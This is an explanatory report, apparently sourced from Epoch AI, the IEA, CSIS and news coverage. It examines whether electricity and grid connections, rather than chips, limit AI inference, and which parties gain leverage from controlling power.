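# Electricity and Grid Access as a Limit on AI Inference, and Who Gains Leverage from It

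## How AI data centers get and use electricity

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers on which companies create and run AI models. Creating a model is called training. For weeks or months, chips perform an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data and adjust the model until it performs well. Running the finished model, whether to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the electricity used in the final training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. A free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

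A single AI reply uses little electricity, but the total is large because there are so many replies. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that inference will use about 80% of the power going to AI servers in 2030, up from about 65% in 2024, with training using the rest.

AI developers have complained for some time that they cannot get grid connections fast enough. Is electricity now the input that limits how much AI models can be run? If so, do the utilities, governments and others who control it gain at the expense of the companies that build the models?

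### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and the size of the fleet

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast electricity flows at a given moment, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount that flows in one hour at a rate of one megawatt. A megawatt is like a speed, and a megawatt-hour is like a distance. A data center that draws 100 MW continuously uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit in national statistics, is a million megawatt-hours.

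For anyone trying to connect a data center, the rate at which it draws electricity matters more than the yearly total, because wires and power plants must be able to handle the highest draw. Smith and colleagues projected that American data centers of all kinds would use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, up from 192 TWh and 4.7% in 2024. Spread evenly over the 8,760 hours of a year, 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW. But operators request larger connections than their data centers use on average, partly to keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assumed that average use is about half the requested capacity, which gives 148 GW of connections. They concede that the 50% figure is not well documented, and at 60% the same electricity would need only about 123 GW.

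The best-known figure for AI alone also measures capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power at once. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for the equipment and cooling around them. For comparison, New York State's demand peaks at about 31 GW and the Netherlands' at 19 GW. In practice, the chips never all run at full power at once, and the estimate includes some that had not yet reached a data center. In July 2026, Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, said that AI drew "tens of gigawatts" and that data centers' power requirements had been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, the total is probably well above 30 GW by now.

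The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, more recently counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, as reported by Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. This figure is not an update of the 30 GW one, because it includes capacity that the owners have yet to build. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, puts the electricity use of all the world's data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of global electricity demand. That share is modest, but it is difficult to get the electricity to particular places by particular dates.

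### From the power plant to the chip

A power plant's generator produces electricity at a moderately high voltage. A transformer, which is a pair of wire coils around an iron core, raises the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts, because high-voltage lines lose less energy. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation, a fenced yard of switches and more transformers that lower the voltage. Distribution lines then carry it to homes and shops. A large data center usually takes its power at a higher voltage than distribution lines carry and has its own substation.

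Inside the site, more transformers lower the voltage, and a bank of batteries supplies power if the grid fails, until the backup generators start. Cables then carry the electricity to the racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator that hold the servers. According to the IEA, a single advanced rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households by 2027. Converters in the rack lower the voltage again, to the very low level that chips need.

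Each link in this chain has its own limit. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that the more immediate danger from AI's growth is therefore a local mismatch between electricity supply and demand, not a global shortage. A country may generate enough electricity while one of its regions lacks the lines or substations to deliver it. Builders can also sometimes plan or contract a large power plant faster than a high-voltage line, which needs land and permits along its whole route.

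Facility power is all the power a data center draws, and IT power is the part that goes to its computing equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of a recent Nvidia system to work out the steps from chip power to facility power. For example, 100,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each have a combined rating of 100 MW.

- The other parts of the servers, such as ordinary processors and the links between chips, multiply this by 1.53, to 153 MW.
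- Network switches and management machines outside the servers multiply it by 1.14. IT power is now about 174 MW.
- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, so that facility power comes to about 244 MW.

The AI chips account for about 40% of the total. The last of the three multipliers is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility power divided by IT power. Smith and colleagues put the American average for sites serving AI equipment at 1.145 in 2024, far below Epoch's 1.4. Part of the gap arises because Epoch calculates the ratio at full load, while Smith and colleagues calculate it over a year.

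A company that announces a "one-gigawatt" data center may mean facility power or IT power. If the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4, a gigawatt of facility power gives the computers about 714 MW, while a gigawatt of IT power requires 1,400 MW for the whole site. The largest operating site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch normally assumes a ratio of 1.2 for operators of Amazon's size, which would put the whole campus at around 1,240 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch's figures for data centers are estimates, mostly from satellite images and permits, and it expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

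### Who controls which part

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy or design chips, put them in data centers and rent out the computing capacity. Developers build the models. Epoch AI tracks five developers at the frontier: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

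AI developers often don't own the infrastructure they use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch's best guess is that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured by peak performance, was in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. Google and Meta both develop models and own many data centers. If grid connections became more valuable, a developer that rents would therefore pay more, and the data center's owner might well profit. For Google, the gain and the loss would fall partly within the same company.

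A utility delivers power to customers, usually has a monopoly on the wires in its territory, and may also own power plants. A grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance from second to second and judges whether the network can carry a large new customer, though in some places the utility does this itself. Regulators approve the utility's prices and the rules for connecting to its network. The host is the town, state or country where the data center stands, and its authorities grant permission to build and can sometimes revoke it.

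### When an input is binding

An AI company needs chips, power, buildings and money, and will say at one time or another that it is short of each. Being short of something is not the same as being held back by it. A simple model makes the difference plain. Measure every input by the amount of computing it could support, in megawatts of IT power, and suppose that the inputs cannot stand in for one another. Output is then equal to the smallest:

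output = min(chips, power, buildings, money)

The first row below describes a company with chips that need 150 MW but only 100 MW of power. Each of the other rows changes one thing about that case.

| Case | Chips | Power | Buildings | Money | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 150 | 100 | 130 | 200 | 100 |
| 50 MW more chips | 200 | 100 | 130 | 200 | 100 |
| 20 MW more power | 150 | 120 | 130 | 200 | 120 |
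| 60 MW more power | 150 | 160 | 130 | 200 | 130 |

At the start, power is the binding constraint, so only more power raises output, and extra chips sit in a warehouse. In the last row, the company has gained 60 MW of power but only 30 MW of output, because buildings have become the limit. A power supplier can therefore hope to be paid for only the first 30 MW until someone puts up another building.

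The same arithmetic works badly for a whole country. Suppose one site has chips for 100 MW and power for 50 MW, while another has chips for 100 MW and power for 150 MW. Chips and power both total 200 MW, but only 150 MW of chips can run. Unless the owner can move chips or electricity between the sites, the first is short of power and the second is short of chips, and national generation statistics may not show either shortage.

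The formula's inputs can also change. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so a company stuck at 100 MW can partly make up for the limit by paying to replace old chips with new ones that do more computing per watt.

Complaints about a shortage are weak evidence that that shortage is what limits AI computing. The IEA described a scramble in 2026 for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital, and expected a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least through the end of 2027. All of these can be in short supply while only one limits how much computing a given site does in a given month.

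### Four ways to use control over power

Marciniak argues that control over such bottlenecks can give states and companies structural power that does not come from military force. In the model above, that power depends on which input is the binding constraint. A supplier gains no leverage by threatening to withhold a slack input, and even a supplier of the binding input has little leverage if the buyer can quickly get the same thing elsewhere. When electricity is the binding input and the buyer can't quickly replace it, a party that can withhold, delay or cut it off has leverage and can use it in four ways.

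Some sellers of electricity or grid access can charge AI data centers well above the ordinary price. Energy costs little compared with hardware, as Ostrovsky points out, and an owner of idle chips would pay the higher price to switch them on. Regulators commonly set a utility's rates to recover its costs, regardless of what a customer would pay, but the owner of an unregulated power plant or of a site with a working grid connection can charge as much as buyers will pay.

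Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server lasts five years, so if servers have already arrived, a year spent waiting for electricity wastes a fifth of their working life. Such a delay gives an official or company leverage only if they can shorten the wait for a favored customer and ask for something in return. Marciniak cites West London, where from 2022 some housing developers heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Data centers had helped use up the local capacity under a first-come, first-served rule. The queue hurt homebuilders without giving anyone much bargaining power.

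A host can refuse a data center outright. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a data center that Google planned in Cerrillos, because the assessment had not considered the effects of climate change on Santiago's aquifer. Google withdrew the design and announced that a new proposal would use air cooling. The dispute concerned water, but a data center needs permission as much as it needs electricity, and here a refusal led Google to change its design. A host that keeps refusing gets no data center, so it is risky for any place that wants the investment to threaten refusal.

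A government can also approve new data centers with conditions. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the country's regulator now requires new ones to provide enough generation or storage to match the maximum power they request from the grid, along with additional renewable supply. Even if the Irish state collects no money from this, the data center's owner pays for the equipment, and the grid has to supply less power when it is most strained.

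## How running AI models turns into electricity demand

AI companies count a language model's work in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model reads a request as input tokens and produces its reply as output tokens. The power this takes is the product of two numbers:

power = tokens per second × energy per token

A joule per second is a watt, so a data center that produces a million tokens a second at 2 joules each draws 2 MW. The same formula gives a rule for growth:

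growth in power = growth in tokens ÷ growth in tokens per joule

If people use ten times as many tokens next year and the equipment gets four times as many tokens out of each joule, power demand rises to 2.5 times its current level. Both formulas are true by definition, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on the numbers put into them. For ordinary chatbots, those numbers are surprisingly small.

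Suppose one billion people, about as many as used ChatGPT each week in June 2026, each send ten messages a day. At Ostrovsky's 0.6 watt-hours (Wh) per message, those messages use 6 GWh a day, or 250 MW on average. That is less than 1% of the 30 GW that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need at full power, even though the 0.6 Wh includes some energy for development.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier and 0.2 GW at the end of 2023. The billion people in the example would use about an eighth of the 2025 capacity. Some of the rest is spare, because OpenAI has to build enough for the afternoon, when more people write to chatbots than in the early morning. But most of AI's electricity use comes from research, training and heavier kinds of inference, where each request takes far more energy than a short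 message to a free chatbot.

### What sets the energy per token

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the arithmetic of inference for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Inference has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together and store intermediate results for each one in the KV cache, so that they don't have to recompute them. During decode, the chips produce output tokens one at a time, and for each one they have to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory. The chips' calculating speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves out of memory, limits decode.

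Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For a reply of 1,000 tokens the rack must do this 1,000 times. However, it can fetch the parameters once and use them for many customers' replies at the same time, which is called batching. For a batch of B customers, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the study's simplified formula is:

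time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and (869 + 0.5B)

The first term is the time for calculations and the second is the time for moving data. Only the larger term counts, because the rack can do both at once by starting one batch's prefill while decoding another. With one customer, the rack spends 869 milliseconds on 1,000 tokens. With 869 customers, it spends about 1,300 milliseconds on 869,000 tokens, or about 580 times as many tokens per second. If the rack drew the same power in both cases, each token would take about 1/580 as much energy. The real saving is smaller, since busy chips draw more power and a single request to a model like Kimi K2.6 doesn't use all its parameters. Above 869 customers, calculation becomes the limit, and a bigger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

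Larger batches therefore lower the cost per token but slow each reply. Erdil (2025) modeled this trade-off in *Inference Economics of Language Models* by searching over batch sizes and ways of dividing a model among chips to find the fastest output possible at each cost per token. A company that sells very fast replies has to use smaller batches, which use more energy per token.

Model size affects electricity demand because a larger model needs more calculation and more memory traffic for each token. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents, or models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, could run at once on the chips that manufacturers can build from 2025 through 2027. The estimate is about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a relatively cheap model, but the paper's figures imply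 only about 33 to 170 million on the most capable models. The same hardware, using roughly the same electricity, therefore supports about 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Context length is the amount of text the model has to take into account. A longer context requires fetching a larger cache for every output token, and the computation needed to process the input grows faster than the input. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's GB200 and newer GB300 chips could produce with Kimi K2.6 at three input lengths. It first checked its formula against 111 real test runs of a nearly identical model and reduced the estimates accordingly.

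The study gives no energy figures, so the last two columns are rough estimates based on its results. The chips fill about 48,000 racks. If each rack needs 200 kW of facility power, the total is 9.6 GW, and dividing that by the number of tokens per second gives the figures in those columns. The 200 kW figure is about what Epoch AI's multipliers for servers, networks and cooling give for 72 chips rated at a little over a kilowatt each.

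| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Joules per output token | Wh per 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 19 | 5.3 |

These figures include the energy for reading the input and assume the racks are always busy. For a reply of the same length, a request with 16 times as much input takes 40 times as much energy.

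Reasoning also adds to energy use. Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token of it takes as much energy to produce as a token of the answer. A model that writes 2,700 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer produces ten times as many tokens as the answer alone, though the user may see only the answer.

Software can lower all of these figures. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, so the chips fetch the large model's parameters less often. Epoch AI estimates that this lets the same hardware produce 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens overall.

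### What an agent's task uses

At each step of a task, an agent sends the model a growing record of the work so far. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has studied recorded sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* reports a median request of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

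Published measurements of a whole agent task's energy use are hard to find, but the table above allows an estimate. SemiAnalysis describes an illustrative session of 20 requests. If each took 5.3 Wh, the session would use about 107 Wh, as much as 180 chatbot messages. That is probably too high, because in Epoch AI's calculation the chips process the whole input from the beginning at every request. In SemiAnalysis's example, 92.6% of the input is already in the cache from earlier steps. If reusing it saves 90% of the energy, the session uses about 11 Wh, or 18 messages. Neither figure includes the energy used to develop the model, and both would be higher if the chips were partly idle.

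If 100 million people each had an agent do ten such tasks a day, the average draw would be between 0.4 and 4.4 GW, compared with 0.25 GW for the billion people in the chatbot example. This is still only part of AI's total power use, but an office worker could easily give an agent far more than ten tasks a day, and some agents run for hours on one task.

A newer benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, measures power directly. It replays recorded coding sessions on a set of chips and finds how many agents the system can run at once, at an acceptable speed, for each megawatt it draws. The energy used per task also depends on how long the task takes. If a system ran 2,000 agents per megawatt, for example, each agent would draw 500 watts, and a one-hour task would use half a kilowatt-hour.

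Agents' share of inference is growing quickly. Programming rose from 11% to about half of AI queries in 2025, according to OpenRouter figures reported by IT-Online, a technology news site. Because programming queries tend to have long inputs, they probably use an even larger share of the energy.

### Is demand for tokens outrunning supply?

Epoch AI made its supply estimates to compare them with demand. It found that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year. The chips' total computing speed grows at the same rate, and their memory bandwidth slightly faster, by a factor of 4.1.

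Nobody publishes the world's demand for tokens, so the study used several substitutes. Google had said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, and the newsletter *Exponential View* estimated about 5 billion a second for all companies. Both numbers had been growing about tenfold a year. Most of these tokens are input. If the ratio of input to output is eight to one, Google was producing about 130 million output tokens a second.

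The study also includes an estimate based on the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly allowed some of its engineers to spend $300 a day on AI. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

For short requests, this is well within the 20 billion tokens per second that the chips could supply. But they could supply only 500 million per second for requests with 128,000 input tokens, so a shortage is quite possible. The difference between the growth rates of demand and supply matters more than the current level of either. If demand grows tenfold each year and supply 3.4-fold, a use that takes up a tenth of capacity today will take up all of it in a little over two years.

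The study acknowledges that the token counts from Google and others don't show which models produced the tokens, and that prices changed while the counts were rising. It may also make the crunch look nearer than it is. The chips in its supply estimate make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, while *Exponential View*'s demand figure covers every company. The token totals may well also include tokens that agents read back from the cache, which take little computation, so as more people use agents, the number of tokens can grow tenfold while the computation grows by much less. On the other hand, companies need many of the chips in the supply estimate for research and can't use them to serve customers. The study makes a good case that demand for long, agentic work is growing faster than the capacity for it. It doesn't establish how large the shortage was in May 2026, although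 Anthropic had already cut some customers' quotas at busy hours.

More recent work suggests that supply for agents is growing faster than Epoch AI had estimated. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by calculating speed. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined the index with chip sales data. It found that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute, a standard measure of raw calculating speed, had grown only 2.6 times. Newer chips have improved most in the respects that matter to agents, but growth of 4.6 times is still less than half the tenfold figure.

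Li's two figures can also be used to estimate how fast the chips' power needs grew. If hardware became 40% more energy-efficient over this period, as it does in a typical year, those needs grew about 1.9-fold (2.6 ÷ 1.4), which is consistent with the rough doubling that Ostrovsky reports. Agentic capacity per watt then grew about 2.5-fold (4.6 ÷ 1.9). If demand for agents' tokens really grew tenfold a year, and hardware were the only source of savings, power would have to quadruple every year to meet it. Power has only been doubling, so some of that demand must go unmet unless companies meet it with smaller models and better software.

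### Why efficiency gains have not reduced the total

Nvidia says its GB300 systems produce up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as its earlier Hopper generation. That is a vendor's best case, but efficiency is clearly improving. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the level. If people had kept asking for the same answers of the same quality, AI's electricity use would have fallen sharply.

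When a service gets cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the energy saving. Economists call this a rebound. If energy per token and price both fall to a quarter and people use twice as many tokens, total energy halves. If they use four times as many, it stays the same, and if they use eight times as many, it doubles. In general, if energy per token and price both fall by a factor of k and use rises by a factor of k^ε, total energy changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). Here ε measures how strongly use responds to price, and efficiency reduces total energy only when ε is below one.

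The steep fall in AI prices and the rapid growth in use don't by themselves show that ε is well above one, because the models also became much better over the same period, and people would have used them more even at the old prices. Ostrovsky's explanation is that companies spend the savings on larger models, which are more capable and therefore attract more customers. In that case, the energy per token doesn't fall nearly as fast as the cost of a fixed level of performance, because customers keep switching to more capable models.

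A shortage of power produces the same result without any change in price. Suppose a company has 100 MW and more customers than it can serve. If its engineers double the number of tokens produced per joule, the company will serve twice as many customers and still draw 100 MW. It has no reason to draw less while there are customers it can't yet serve.

AI's power use would fall only if tokens per joule grew faster than the number of tokens. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models when capacity is tight, which could slow the growth in power use considerably if those models are good enough that few people want anything better. A glut of computing could also curb power use. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the chips they expect by the end of 2027 served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would have to earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year.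 Continued fivefold growth, which would be extraordinary, would bring the leading developers' revenue to about $1 trillion. If there isn't enough paying demand, companies will leave some chips idle or order fewer, and efficiency gains could then reduce electricity use.

### How much of the demand is inference?

Research and training use the same kinds of chips and the same electricity supply as inference, so a power shortage isn't necessarily caused by inference. The best evidence on the split is Epoch AI's data on OpenAI, whose computing capacity went about half to inference and half to research and development (R&D) in 2025. In 2024, R&D took the larger share. These figures probably leave out the computing that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including it would add about 25% to OpenAI's total,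 which would raise inference's share to about 60%.

The final training run for a new model uses a fairly small share of a developer's computing. Most R&D computing goes to experiments and to models that developers never release. Ostrovsky reports that final runs took less than 25% of R&D computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that share still held at OpenAI in 2025, final runs used less than an eighth of the company's total computing.

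The five frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If all five split their computing between inference and R&D as OpenAI did, their inference, which includes running the leading chatbots and agents, used less than a quarter of the world total. Cloud companies that sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have used up to another 5%. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, image and video generation, and recommender systems, such as the models that choose posts for an Instagram feed. Choosing those posts is also inference, which helps explain why Smith and colleagues could assume that inference took 65% of AI servers' power in 2024, when OpenAI was still spending more on R&D than on inference.

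The categories are also getting harder to separate. When OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, the agents run inference, but for research. This use, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If AI agents come to do most AI research, nearly all of a developer's electricity could go to inference, with only part of that inference serving customers.

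Training can strain the grid more than inference does, even where it uses less energy in total. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), inference sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and their demand rises and falls smoothly over the day as millions of people make separate requests. Training sites range from hundreds of megawatts to a projected 10 GW, and because their chips work in step on a single job, a site's draw can jump by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Companies also have more freedom in where they put inference, while a large training run needs a great deal of power in one place or in a few closely linked ones. Ostrovsky attributes the yearly doubling of data centers' power requirements to the growing size of training runs.

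Inference is therefore a large and probably growing cause of electricity demand, but it isn't the only one, and developers can shift computing between uses. A developer that can't get more electricity may postpone experiments and use the chips to serve paying customers, at least for a while. The shortage would then slow research first, and customers might hardly notice it.

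## Whether power or chips is the scarcer input

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described how Anthropic's paying customers kept running into usage limits and outages because the company's servers couldn't keep up with demand. A company can run short of computing because it lacks chips or because it lacks the power and grid connections to run them, and its customers would see the same error messages either way. The owners of electricity and grid connections have leverage if power is the binding constraint, and the makers of chips and memory have it if chips are.

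### How to tell the two shortages apart

The two shortages would leave different traces:

| | If power is binding | If chips are binding |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | Some sit in storage | They run almost as soon as they arrive |
| Buildings with power | Tenants compete for them and pay a premium | Some stand partly empty, waiting for hardware |
| Prices | Buyers pay far more for electricity that comes sooner | Chips and memory become more expensive |
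| Waiting times | Grid connections, turbines and transformers take longer | Chips and their components take longer |

Idle chips are good evidence of a power shortage, but a shortage can exist without them, because a company that knows its data center will be late can order fewer chips or take delivery later. Prices and waiting times are also imperfect evidence, because companies order years ahead. Memory for a chip that will run in 2028 can be expensive today even if today's data centers have no room for it.

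How long idle chips wait for power also matters. Suppose that the power needed by all the chips delivered so far doubles every year, and that each new chip waits three months for electricity. The running fleet is then always 84% as large as the delivered fleet. With a six-month wait it is 71%, and with a year's wait it is half. In all three cases the running fleet still doubles every year, because chip deliveries set the pace. Its growth slows only if the wait keeps getting longer.

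### The case for power

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report from about early 2025, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It bases this mainly on how data center builders behave. They care far more about how quickly they can get electricity after deciding to build than about the price of power or land. In northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, they faced waits of up to seven years. In Memphis, xAI didn't want to wait for the grid, so it rented mobile gas generators, whose electricity costs much more than a large power plant's. The report also states that the biggest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned, but it doesn't estimate how many chips were idle.

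The United States has power plants rated at 1,318 GW in total, 172 GW more than in 2010, but it may have little to spare when demand is highest because some plants can't be relied on then. CSIS adjusted the national total using the percentages that PJM, the largest American grid operator, applies to each type of plant. PJM counts 84% of a coal plant's rated capacity and 13% of a solar farm's. If 10 GW of solar replaces 10 GW of coal, the rated total stays the same, but the amount PJM counts on falls from 8.4 GW to 1.3 GW. By this measure, American capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have shrunk. The adjustment is rough, since other grid operators use different percentages.

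The best-known report of idle chips came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the BG2 podcast of October 31, 2025. According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, the host asked whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a surplus of computing in the next two or three years. Nadella answered that Microsoft's biggest problem was power. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that a company in this position may have "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem now. He said he had enough chips but lacked "warm shells", finished data center buildings with electricity ready for the computers.

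A warm shell can be late because the utility is slow, a transformer hasn't arrived or the builder is behind schedule, so Nadella's complaint covers buildings as well as power. He didn't say how many chips were waiting. He also had a commercial motive, since Microsoft rents out computing and investors were worried that the industry was building too much of it. Still, chief executives gain little by admitting that expensive equipment is sitting unused, so the remark is probably a fair description of Microsoft in the autumn of 2025. It is weaker evidence about other companies, and it is now more than a year old.

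Construction delays are more recent evidence. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and blames a shortage of electrical equipment. Transformers that used to take 24 to 30 months to arrive now take four or five years. The figure combines projects that are a few months late with projects that nobody will ever build, and developers tend to announce more than they finish. Still, several gigawatts is a large shortfall, even if equipment shortages explain only part of it.

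A later paper, CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, goes further and asserts that power supply, "not silicon", now limits how quickly companies can deploy new AI computing. Its "Watt's Law" holds that AI capability grows with the available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system. The formula is useful for thinking about a company that has plenty of chips, but it leaves out the number of chips, so it can't be evidence that power is scarcer. The paper also cites a warning from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, that energy use could limit training. ASML has a commercial interest in that warning because its machines help manufacturers make more efficient chips.

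### The grid limit at Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI and Oracle, is often cited as a place where the grid stopped an AI company from expanding. In January 2025, Oracle's Larry Ellison said the site could grow to 20 buildings. Late that year, people involved in the projects told The Information, a technology news outlet, that the grid operator could supply only eight without new transmission lines, which would take several years to build.

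That made power the binding constraint on a ninth building, but power probably didn't hold back the first eight. When the report appeared, Crusoe had just put up the frame of the eighth building and expected the campus to reach 1.2 GW by mid-2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation. If the grid could supply all eight buildings, the gap is more likely due to unfinished construction, missing electrical equipment or missing chips than to a shortage of power.

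In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped a planned expansion at Abilene because financing negotiations dragged on and OpenAI's needs changed. The expansion would have added 600 MW, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026), and OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure said the company would add capacity at its other sites instead. Oracle called the reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware pointed out that Oracle's statement didn't address whether it had given up the lease for the expansion. Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt and was spending more cash than it took in.

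Meta considered leasing the space, and Nvidia helped with the talks. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of March, Crusoe was working with Microsoft on two buildings next to OpenAI's campus and an on-site power plant to go with them. This was five months after Nadella's complaint about warm shells. In a power shortage, tenants should compete for good sites and pay extra to get electricity sooner, as happened here. But a rich enough company could get around the shortage, and the reported reasons for OpenAI's and Oracle's departure had little to do with electricity.

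### Why Epoch AI considers power the smaller problem

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and three colleagues, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, arguing that energy is cheap relative to hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too.

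A recent deal suggests how much more chips cost than the electricity to run them. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors committed $34.5 billion to buy a little more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. That is about $7 billion a year. Running 1 GW for a year takes 8.76 million MWh, which would cost $0.7 billion at an illustrative $80 per MWh. If that price tripled, the owner would pay $1.4 billion more each year. Leaving the chips switched off for a year would waste about $7 billion, five times as much.

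CSIS and Ostrovsky both cite xAI's generators in Memphis but draw opposite conclusions. CSIS reasons that a company that rents expensive generators must be desperate for power. Ostrovsky notes that xAI got a 140 MW data center running in 122 days, which suggests that a determined company can find power quickly. The grid connection was the binding constraint in Memphis, but xAI found a substitute in four months. They disagree, in effect, about how many other companies can do the same.

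The evidence favors CSIS a little more than the Memphis example alone suggests. According to a designer of private power systems quoted by The Information, buyers turned to small gas turbines when waits for large ones reached five to seven years, and by late 2025 the makers of small turbines were nearly sold out until 2028. The designer sells alternatives to the grid, but if he is right, later buyers won't get power this way as quickly as the first few did.

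Ostrovsky also says the American grid could free up 76 GW of capacity if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks. For a data center that runs constantly, this equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. CSIS found almost no spare capacity in the country, but it counted what is left at the peak, while the 76 GW is available in the other hours. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be cutting their use at peaks if it were easy.

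### The case for chips

An AI chip has a logic die, which does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data. Manufacturers join them on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic.

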